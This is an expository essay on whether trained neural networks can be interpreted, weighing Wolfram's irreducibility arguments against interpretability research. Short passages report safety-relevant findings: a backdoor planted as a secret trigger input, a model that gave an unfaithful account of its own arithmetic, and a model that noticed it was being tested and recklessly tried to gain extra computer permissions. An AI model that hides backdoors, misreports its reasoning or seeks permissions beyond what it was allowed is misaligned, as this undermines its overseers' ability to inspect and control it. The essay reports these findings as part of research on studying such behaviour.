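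| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one unit it can't do without | polynomial time | unknown |
| Units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | polynomial time | unknown |

The search in the first row is harder when the circuit must work on every input, because even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult. With 100 binary inputs, there are about 10³⁰ combinations on which it might fail. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful in tests often fail on other inputs.

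The searches in the first four rows remain hard even when the number of layers, the size of the weights or the size of the circuit is limited. Unless standard conjectures are false, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of units.

The search in the fifth row is much easier. Suppose the complete network gives the right output and removing all its units gives a wrong one. If a researcher removes the units one at a time, in any order, the output must change from right to wrong at some step. The circuit just before that step is sufficient, and it needs the next unit removed. A program can find such a step by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes about ten tests for a network of 1,000 units. But the circuit may contain hundreds of other units that it doesn't need.

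Arthur Conmy and colleagues devised a widely used algorithm that works similarly, testing one component at a time and removing it if the behaviour barely changes without it. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this algorithm is well suited to finding circuits like those in the fifth row. It is unlikely to find the smallest circuits reliably, because it runs in polynomial time.

They also found that checking for redundancy is feasible on a small scale. Someone can choose 20 units and test whether removing each combination of them changes the output, which takes about a million tests for one input. Checking every input is feasible only if the network also has few input units.

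These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The NP-complete searches can be converted into logical problems and given to solvers that often work well, like the one Wolfram used to find his smallest arrays. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the searches easier, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

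Researchers may also not need the smallest circuit. Nanda and his colleagues explained most of the addition network by grouping 433 units according to their frequencies. Vilas and colleagues note that people have used larger components to explain how language models retrieve facts, without describing individual units.

*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) comes closest to proving a link between irreducibility and difficulty of interpretation. Vital neurons are those whose removal stops some behaviour. Finding them from a description of the circuit is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof shows that even simulating the circuit is this hard. A single pass through a layered network is quick to simulate, so the difficulty must come from circuits that keep running.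 A hundred units that are each on or off have about 10³⁰ joint states, and a circuit may pass through a large share of them.

Work on feasible searches continues, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### The complexity gap theorem

Another limit applies to the length of an explanation, however much time people have to find it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function g. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which here is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The complexity gap theorem is:

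if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

The constant c depends only on the machine that runs the programs. The proof is that if g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be no larger than K(g).

The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for f, which may be far shorter than the network's list of weights. If a network adds every pair of numbers modulo 113 correctly, "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" is an exact explanation by Rao's definition. It leaves out any angles and frequencies the network uses, because the explanation g only has to match the outputs.

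Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, and is low even for rule 30. The theorem therefore does not support the inference from irreducibility to unexplainability. Nobody knows K(f) for a real language model, since no general procedure can compute it.

How much the unavoidable error matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 correctly, except that it gives 3 as the answer to 5 + 4. The explanation "it adds modulo 113" is then wrong for one of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Someone who wants to know how the network adds can ignore this error. But if an attacker planted it as a backdoor, a secret input that triggers harmful behaviour, it is the one thing a safety inspector needs to find. Adding the exception would make the explanation exact and require only about 20 more binary digits, to specify the pair and the answer.

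Some functions have no such short correction. Rao considers random yes-or-no functions of n binary digits, whose complete tables have 2ⁿ entries. Rao's proof shows that any explanation up to about 18 per cent of the table's length is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The paper claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. A program could list the correct answers for 60 per cent of the inputs and answer "no" for the rest, and it would be wrong only about 20 per cent of the time.

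Unlike a random function, a trained network often has outputs that change gradually as its inputs change. Rao shows that a grid of sample values can approximate any function of this kind, but the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten divisions per input, three inputs need 1,000 cells and 100 inputs need 10¹⁰⁰. The number of cells is only an upper limit on how long an explanation has to be, because some functions of 100 inputs, such as the average of 100 numbers, can be explained in one sentence.

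Rao also concludes that no regulator can allow unrestricted AI capabilities while requiring explanations that are both understandable to people and almost free of error. A regulator could avoid the conflict by requiring explanations only of particular decisions. Rao shows that such local explanations can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Most people would expect a reason if 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the general principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center, which looks for explanations of neural networks' behaviour, turned this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

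The circuits are reversible, so their inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Each has 3n wires carrying 0s and 1s. The center suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of gates. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations to them.

The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 3, there are 64 inputs that end in three zeros. If a circuit shuffles its inputs randomly, each of these has a one in eight chance of producing an output that also ends in three zeros, so we expect about eight to do so. The chance that none does is less than one in 5,000. With n = 10, it is about one in 10^445.

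Some circuits have this property for a simple reason. If a circuit flips every wire, an input that ends in zeros always produces an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some reason that can be checked. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, the program accepts some explanation of polynomial length;
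- for 99 per cent of random circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

An explanation that the checker accepts is evidence that a circuit has the property, but it need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires unchanged and shuffles the other 2n with no visible pattern. It then has about a 37 per cent chance of having the property. For the circuits that do have it, the unchanged wires may be the only explanation anyone can give. The checker must accept that explanation, so it will also accept it for similar circuits that lack the property.

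If the checker were never allowed to accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, because it would mean that whenever an instance of an NP problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The conjecture allows mistakes on 1 per cent of random circuits, which makes it much weaker.

The center chose this property because the coincidence in an earlier version, that a circuit outputs 1 for every input, was too easy to check. A checker could try a few random inputs and needed no explanation. Inputs that break the present property can be too rare to find by sampling.

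Wolfram describes training as finding some wild computation that "just happens to achieve the right results". Researchers at the Alignment Research Center start from the opposite intuition, that some structure in the weights must explain why a trained network predicts text far better than one with random weights.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, points out that ten binary digits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so an event with a 1 per cent chance should happen in about ten of them without any reason. The same reasoning applies to Wolfram's search among 7.6 trillion automaton rules for a pattern that dies after 40 steps. If one rule in a million did this by chance, there would be more than seven million such rules, and the success of the search would need no further explanation. The principle applies only when a coincidence is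 too unlikely for the number of possibilities searched.

The center's researchers want explanations that a program can use, for example to estimate how often a model will behave dangerously. They don't expect people to understand these explanations, so the conjecture could be true even if Wolfram is right that there is no human-level account.

The conjecture remains unproved in 2026. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards a version for neural networks. They propose replacing the random circuit with a randomly weighted network, and the unlikely property with the property that the network never gives an all-negative output for any of a chosen set of inputs. Having this property is an outrageous coincidence only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent.

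They found that this depends on the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to its sum. The outputs become independent in deep, very wide networks if the function is not a straight line and averages zero over inputs that follow the standard bell curve. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4. Subtracting that average is enough to meet the condition. The table shows how the correlation changes in a very wide network if two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5:

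| Activation function | Start | One layer later | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus its average | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The result applies to untrained networks, and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with the depth. Dunbar and Aaronson take no side on the conjecture. If it is true, they regard it as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can understand may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

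*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the no-coincidence principle to hold for many systems that can be compressed, but not for circuits in general.

The Alignment Research Center has turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a member of the center's staff, reports an algorithm that does this for multi-layer perceptrons by calculating how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. The algorithm works on average over possible weights. To handle trained networks, whose weights are unusual, researchers would have to identify the structure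 that training has added. The staff member writes that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

Most cryptographers also believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. This is one reason the center wants to monitor networks during training.

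### Guarantees and computational power

People who rely on a system may care more about what it will never do than about how it works. Wolfram sees a trade-off between restricting a system to computations whose results people can foresee and letting it use the full range of computation, which means accepting surprises. He applies this to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and expects that no set of rules can exclude every unwelcome consequence.

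One version of the trade-off is a theorem. Suppose a programming language allows only programs that are certain to stop, and another program can list them as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Define a new function:

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1

We can compute d(n) by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding 1 to the result, and this procedure always stops. But d differs from every program on the list, because d and pₙ give different results for the input n. The language therefore can't express d. For the same reason, any language that guarantees every program will stop can't express some computable functions.

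Requiring every program to stop often rules out little that is needed in practice. Coq, which checked the Busy Beaver proof, accepts only functions that it can verify will stop. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues still used it to write a compiler for the programming language C and to prove that the compiled programs behave as the originals specify. A program in such a language can also run rule 30 for any number of steps chosen in advance, so a process can be irreducible and still be guaranteed to stop.

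Hector Zenil and co-authors argued in 2025, drawing on undecidability and irreducibility, that complete alignment is mathematically impossible for AI systems capable of universal computation. They proposed accepting some misalignment and relying on varied, competing AI agents to keep one another in check. Undecidability rules out a test that gives the right answer for every possible system, but developers don't have to certify every possible system. They can build one that is easy to check and reject any design they can't verify.

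In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, follow their specification. Later proofs established that a program running on seL4 can't change memory it has no permission to change. This holds even for a program whose behaviour nobody can predict, because the guarantee depends on the kernel rather than on what the program computes. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly.

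Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reports a newer impossibility result by Agarwal and colleagues. According to its summary, no procedure for verifying alignment can reject all misaligned systems, cover every input and run in polynomial time. A procedure that rejected every system would meet all three requirements as summarised, so the result must also require the procedure to accept at least some aligned systems. Verification by design relies on the freedom to reject aligned systems, since a developer can discard a safe design that is too hard to check.

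People can also verify some networks after training. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each of which had 300 hidden units. Verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, but these networks were small enough to verify, and they could state each property as a condition on a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

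A language model is far larger, and it is much harder to say exactly what should be proved about it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* observes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and describes the question of what a system should be aligned to as the most neglected part of the Alignment Research Center's plans. Developers can still prove narrower claims, such as that a model has no access to a certain file, but these cover only the harms that somebody has thought to specify.

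## How human-like the computations inside trained networks are

Theorems about the worst case or about all programs do not establish how any particular language model works. To find out whether a model's computation is alien, researchers have to compare its internal workings with the parts, concepts and steps a person would use. A program can match people on one of these and not on another. For example, small networks trained on modular addition, which is the arithmetic of adding hours on a clock, use trigonometry that engineers know but would not use for this task.

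### Adding two numbers along parallel paths

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic, arrives at its answers to short prompts. Their method has four stages:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's multi-layer perceptrons, using 30 million features of which only a few are active at once. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a rhyme.
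2. For one prompt, work out how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, and draw the result as a graph that ends at the next token. Whatever the second network fails to reproduce enters the graph as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. Delete the weak connections, and group features with related meanings by hand.
4. Suppress or swap some of these groups in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

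For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths that run side by side:

| Path | Early feature | Middle feature | Late feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | add something near 57 | something near 36 plus something near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | add something ending in 9 | a 6 plus a 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The two late features together give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate that is off by less than 5 identifies the right one. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 from 85. Neither path carries a 1, because the rough estimate already determines the tens digit.

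When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance. A schoolbook explanation from a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the schoolbook method.

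The feature for "a 6 plus a 9" also responds to texts that contain no visible sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the feature helps to predict the final 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "a 9 plus a 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The model thus reuses the same part wherever it needs to add two numbers with these endings, as a programmer would reuse a routine. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work the question of how the model detects that a text calls for addition.

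This method of adding is unfamiliar as a complete procedure, though half of it is the table of single-digit sums that children memorise. It is also easy to explain, even though nobody designed it and Wolfram's argument treats such computations as ones that people probably can't explain.

### Chess ideas taken from AlphaZero

Language models learn from human writing, so we would expect them to pick up some human concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a harder test, because it reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. A second method, which looked for recurring patterns of activity without human labels, also found several that people could interpret.

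Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They first compared the network's activity on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5 per cent. They took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games might contain something the grandmasters' games lack.

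To find individual concepts, the researchers used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations before each move. They compared the line of play it selected with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activity, involving as few units as possible, along which the selected line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at each step. Such a direction may represent the idea behind the plan.

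Many of these directions would represent familiar ideas, or would apply to only one position, so the researchers used two filters:

- Teachability: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- Novelty: they checked whether they could rebuild the direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

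Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
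| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the grandmasters went from solving 13 out of 52 puzzles to solving 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposed the black king enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose the game. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are both standard ideas, but giving up a queen for a long-term advantage goes against what players learn.

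The study was small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and any whole-number gains that fit these figures have a standard error of at least 0.3. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves, though players of this strength look for them anyway.

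It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers had trouble putting the concepts into words, and admit that it may not be obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. If the gains are real, the players learned a skill from examples without getting an account of the network's mechanism, so by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard they were not given an explanation. But a concept that a person can learn to use from four worked examples can't be wholly beyond human understanding.

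### Words in the middle layers

Other parts of a language model's computation resemble the steps a person would take. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active as an intermediate step, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features, so the model combines two-step inference with something closer to a memorised association.

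The same model uses many of the same features for "the opposite of small" in English, French and Chinese. When it writes a rhyming couplet, features for words that could end the second line sometimes become active before that line begins. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the tools missed some cases.

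Researchers had chosen these examples one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a more systematic approach in July 2026. They asked which internal states of a model make it likely to say a given word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after a table of rates of change. If h is the activity at one layer and position t, and f is the activity in the final layer at the same or a later position t′, the table for that layer is:

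J = average of ∂f(t′)/∂h(t)

Each entry of J measures how much a small change to one number in h changes one number in the final layer, averaged over all pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. The lens multiplies h by J and then applies the model's own final step, which turns activity into a score for each word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

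Averaging over many unrelated texts removes most links between ideas and words that hold only in particular contexts. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, where the idea of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely even though the two have no general connection.

Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to one direction in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that combine only a few of these directions, with no negative amounts. The restriction to a few is essential because the vocabulary has more words than the activity has dimensions, so unrestricted combinations might cover every possible state. The number of directions allowed is partly arbitrary.

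When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it simply counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had registered a bug in some code or a suspicious search result. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it did badly at more complex reasoning without written steps. When the model is asked for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "France" appears in the J-space, and replacing it with "China" changes the answer to China's currency.

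Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. Its important claim for interpretability is that the states a model can put into words are also the ones it uses for its harder reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses in detail the separate question of whether the comparison has any bearing on minds.

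The lens returns sensible intermediate concepts only in the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers it returns noise, and in the last few it mostly returns the word the model is about to write. This pattern is some evidence of human-like computation, although the lens can only return words from the vocabulary and would do so even if the activity corresponded to nothing people have a word for. The experiments in which changing a concept changed the answer are stronger evidence, because changing an arbitrary label would be unlikely to have the right effect.

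The lens misses many concepts that take more than one token to name, and Gurnee and colleagues say that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. They describe a small set of readable states alongside a much larger amount of processing that the model can't report. The two paths for 36 + 59 fit this description, since the model used them but couldn't describe them. The readable part may be the most similar to human thought, so we can't assume that the rest resembles it too.

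### Whether different models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even if one network learns from text and another from pictures. They reasoned that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, and that text and pictures come from the same world. If every network instead represented the world in its own way, researchers would have to start again with each one.

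"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether vision models and language models agree about which items are similar, by giving pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each captioned picture, it listed the ten most similar items according to each model. If two of the ten appear on both lists, the item scores 0.2. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more closely with the vision models, but the highest average scores were only about 0.16. With about a thousand items, chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement was real, but most of the items on the two lists still differed. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement.

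A 2025 test gave stronger evidence for models of text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues studied programs that turn a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a translator to convert one program's embeddings into another's without showing it the same passage in both forms. The translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The translation could hardly have worked unless the two programs arranged passages similarly.

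In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the earlier evidence had been misleading, because common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real relationship. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared on measures of the overall arrangement of items, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. So two models may both place spaniels near terriers but differ in how far they place dogs from teapots.

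Convergence between networks also doesn't make them human-like, because two networks could share a representation that no person uses. The networks in these studies learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take. Networks can also share a representation but use different steps. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles but combine them differently. Convergence would still help researchers, because an account of one model would be a good starting point for explaining the next.

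### Networks trained with few connections

The models discussed so far were trained for performance alone, and researchers tried to read them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero throughout training. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit could therefore read from and write to only a few others.

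One comparison of sparse and ordinary networks used 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activity. Among networks with similar general performance, the circuits in the sparse ones were on average about 16 times smaller.

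The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to any quotation mark. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark. It copies the value of the second unit to the end of the text.
3. That value decides which mark the network writes.

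A programmer might well write the same procedure. Another circuit works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, whereas a person would keep a count. The average gets weaker as the text gets longer, and the researchers used this to predict inputs that would make the network fail. Predicting failures is a stricter test of an explanation than accounting for correct answers, and this explanation passed it even though the method it describes is unfamiliar.

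A sparse network needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one to match its performance, partly because current chips are designed for tables of numbers with few zeros. With a fixed network size, making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to read but the network less capable. Making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both readability and capability. But the team hadn't managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and commercial models have billions of weights.

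For now, Wolfram may be right in practice that demanding intelligible networks would forfeit the successes of machine learning, because no company could spend a hundred times more on its largest models. But the obstacle in these results is the amount of computation needed, rather than the irreducibility he cites. The sparse networks performed as well as small ordinary ones, so at that size the ability was compatible with a readable mechanism. They needed more computation, but better chips or training methods might reduce the amount. If irreducibility were the obstacle, some tasks would have no readable solution however much computation was used, and the experiment found no such task among its 20. All of them were easy, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about the abilities that make large models useful.

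Starting from a trained network may also make it possible to gain readability with less loss of ability. The version of GPT-2 with fewer attention connections predicts text almost as well as the original. But removing attention connections leaves the perceptrons as tangled as before, so the gain in readability is smaller too.

### How much current methods explain

Nobody can give a meaningful percentage for how much of a large model's behaviour researchers understand. Lindsey and colleagues come closest, estimating that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is a share of short prompts rather than of the model's behaviour, and they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms even for the successful prompts. The examples they published were also chosen from those successes.

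Some of the failures occur because the second network imitates only the perceptrons, and the method copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. When Claude answers the French version of "the opposite of small", the idea of an opposite has its effect partly by changing the attention patterns, and the graph can't show that step. The tool's design leaves out mechanisms of this kind, however simple or complex they are.

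The method is also limited by the human effort it requires. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, and each graph explains only one output token. At three hours per graph, explaining a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, well over a year of one person's working time. Anthropic hoped that AI systems could help with this work.

Astral Codex Ten recounts the excitement of 2023, when sparse autoencoders first separated a small model's activity into features with clear meanings, and the disappointment that followed. By 2025, teams that analysed the same model had obtained different features, and many features had turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature that supposedly stood for God might respond to any text with a tone of awe, or to texts with no apparent connection. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the features usually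 did no better than simpler methods.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it cut back its work on the autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now preferred problems in which a partial understanding could be useful and progress was measurable. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) similarly found that most research deals with fragments of the task, such as locating a feature or separating features that share a unit.

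Developers now combine several partial methods when they test a new model. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a probe to estimate how often Claude Mythos Preview registered that it was in a test, with results between 8 and 17 per cent. The company also studied cases in which the model acted recklessly, such as by trying to gain extra permissions on a computer, and found that features for security risks were active at the time. Blocking those features made the model more reckless. The features had apparently helped restrain it, so blocking them was the wrong remedy even though they were labelled correctly.

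Some newer tools train one AI system to describe another's internal activity in plain English. This can help people spot problems, but the system writing the descriptions is itself a trained network that nobody understands, and its descriptions are sometimes guesses. Even if a description is correct, people learn what the model is computing on a particular occasion but not how.

### What OpenAI's chief scientist meant by an alien mind

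Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a similar assessment in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026). He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", since it results from repeating one simple adjustment an enormous number of times. He says researchers can discover small mechanisms inside such a system, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but its overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand". He adds that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

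Pachocki's view sounds like Wolfram's conclusion, but he doesn't argue from irreducibility or claim that an explanation is impossible. He says the systems work through abstract concepts and can imitate aspects of human behaviour, and neither suggests that their computations have no human-like parts. He finds them alien mainly because of how they came about and what that means for their behaviour. Machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so people can't assume that it follows human principles, or that it will extend those principles to new situations as a person would. He also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning.

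A model could be alien in this sense and still be easy to interpret. The bracket circuit is a tiny example. It gives the same answers as a human on ordinary inputs but different answers on long ones, for a reason anyone can follow. Human-like computations can also be hard to interpret. Human brains follow human principles by definition, but neuroscientists can't explain most of what they do.

### Not yet understood and not understandable

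Several gaps in the understanding of trained networks have closed because researchers improved their methods, with no change to the networks. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed disorderly until researchers described them in terms suited to multiplication. The Jacobian lens found readable content in layers where an older tool, which assumed that every layer stores information in the same form, had returned nonsense. The size of the unexplained part of a language model therefore does not show that people could never understand it, though it is often cited as if it did.

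Showing that something in a model cannot be understood would require a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that every accurate account of it is too long for a person to take in. Such proofs exist for random functions, but nobody has one for an ability of a language model. The reuse of one addition feature in sums, tables and journal references suggests that at least some abilities are far from random. Nobody has proved that models can be understood, either. The successful explanations come disproportionately from arithmetic, geography and grammar, where people already had a theory and knew what a good explanation would look like.

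Much of what a model has learned may fit neither description. Nothing about Texas implies that its capital is Austin, so a model that gives the right answer must store that fact, and any complete explanation of the model must include it. The same is true of millions of other names, dates and irregular verbs. A full account of a language model would therefore be too long for anyone to hold in mind, even if every mechanism in the model were simple. People could still look up any entry and understand it, as they do with an encyclopaedia.

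## Whether alien computation amounts to a mind

Wolfram describes alien computation as alien intelligence. He finds it in cellular automata, altered neural networks and the weather, and he bases this on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, a thesis from *A New Kind of Science*.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram counts any process that follows definite rules as a computation, whether it involves black and white cells or air and water. He writes that almost all processes "that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of ...".

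The Principle implies that nothing in nature, including a brain, carries out more sophisticated computations than a universal computer can. Most computer scientists would accept this limit, which resembles the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The Principle also makes what Wolfram calls a much stronger statement, that almost everything that is not obviously simple reaches this limit.

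Proofs of universality only partly support the stronger claim. Cook's construction for rule 110 needs a carefully prepared starting row, whereas Wolfram holds that the rules and the starting state can be as simple as you like, so rule 30 should qualify even when it starts from one black cell. He accepts that proving a wide range of systems universal might still not establish the Principle. The book's website, Wolfram Science, extends the Principle to almost any piece of complex behaviour. It describes each piece as a "lump of computation" equivalent to the others, much as physicists treat many kinds of molecular motion as heat.

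Nobody can measure a computation's sophistication the way physicists can measure heat. Harry Foundalis's critical essay *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* points out that Wolfram's book never states the Principle formally, though the essay grants that the Church–Turing thesis is also stated only in words.

The phrase "obviously simple" is also a problem. Rule 90 produces a random-looking pattern when started from a random row, yet the pattern has a shortcut. Wolfram could call rule 90 an exception, since the Principle covers only "almost all" processes, or say it was simple all along. If people can reclassify every counterexample once they find its shortcut, hardly any evidence could count against the Principle.

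Wolfram has tried to say what would count against his principle of computational equivalence. Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Wolfram* (2003), a listener's notes on one of his talks, records several possibilities: rule 30 might not be universal, rule 110 might contain a regularity that is neither repetition nor nesting, or human thought might exceed what computers can do. Whether rule 30 is universal remains an open question.

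### From the weather to alien intelligence

In *Intelligence in the Universe*, Wolfram observes that people usually associate intelligence with the ability to do sophisticated computations. If they are right, and the Principle of Computational Equivalence is true, intelligence should be "all over the place". People already say that the weather has a mind of its own, and he thinks the phrase is more accurate than they realise.

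Wolfram argues that learning, adaptation and abstraction do not set intelligence apart, because other systems can show them too. A fluid that carves a lasting pattern in a solid surface has a kind of memory. A fluid flowing round an obstacle adapts to it, in the sense that it minimises the energy it dissipates. He also holds that any feature of a computation can serve as an abstract representation of the input. He guesses that no general definition of intelligence exists, and that every workable one depends on details of human intelligence. He regards those details and people's history as "in effect the only important thing about us".

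In these examples, people stretch words such as "learning" to cover a fluid without showing that the fluid can do what a learner does, such as improve at a task after making mistakes.

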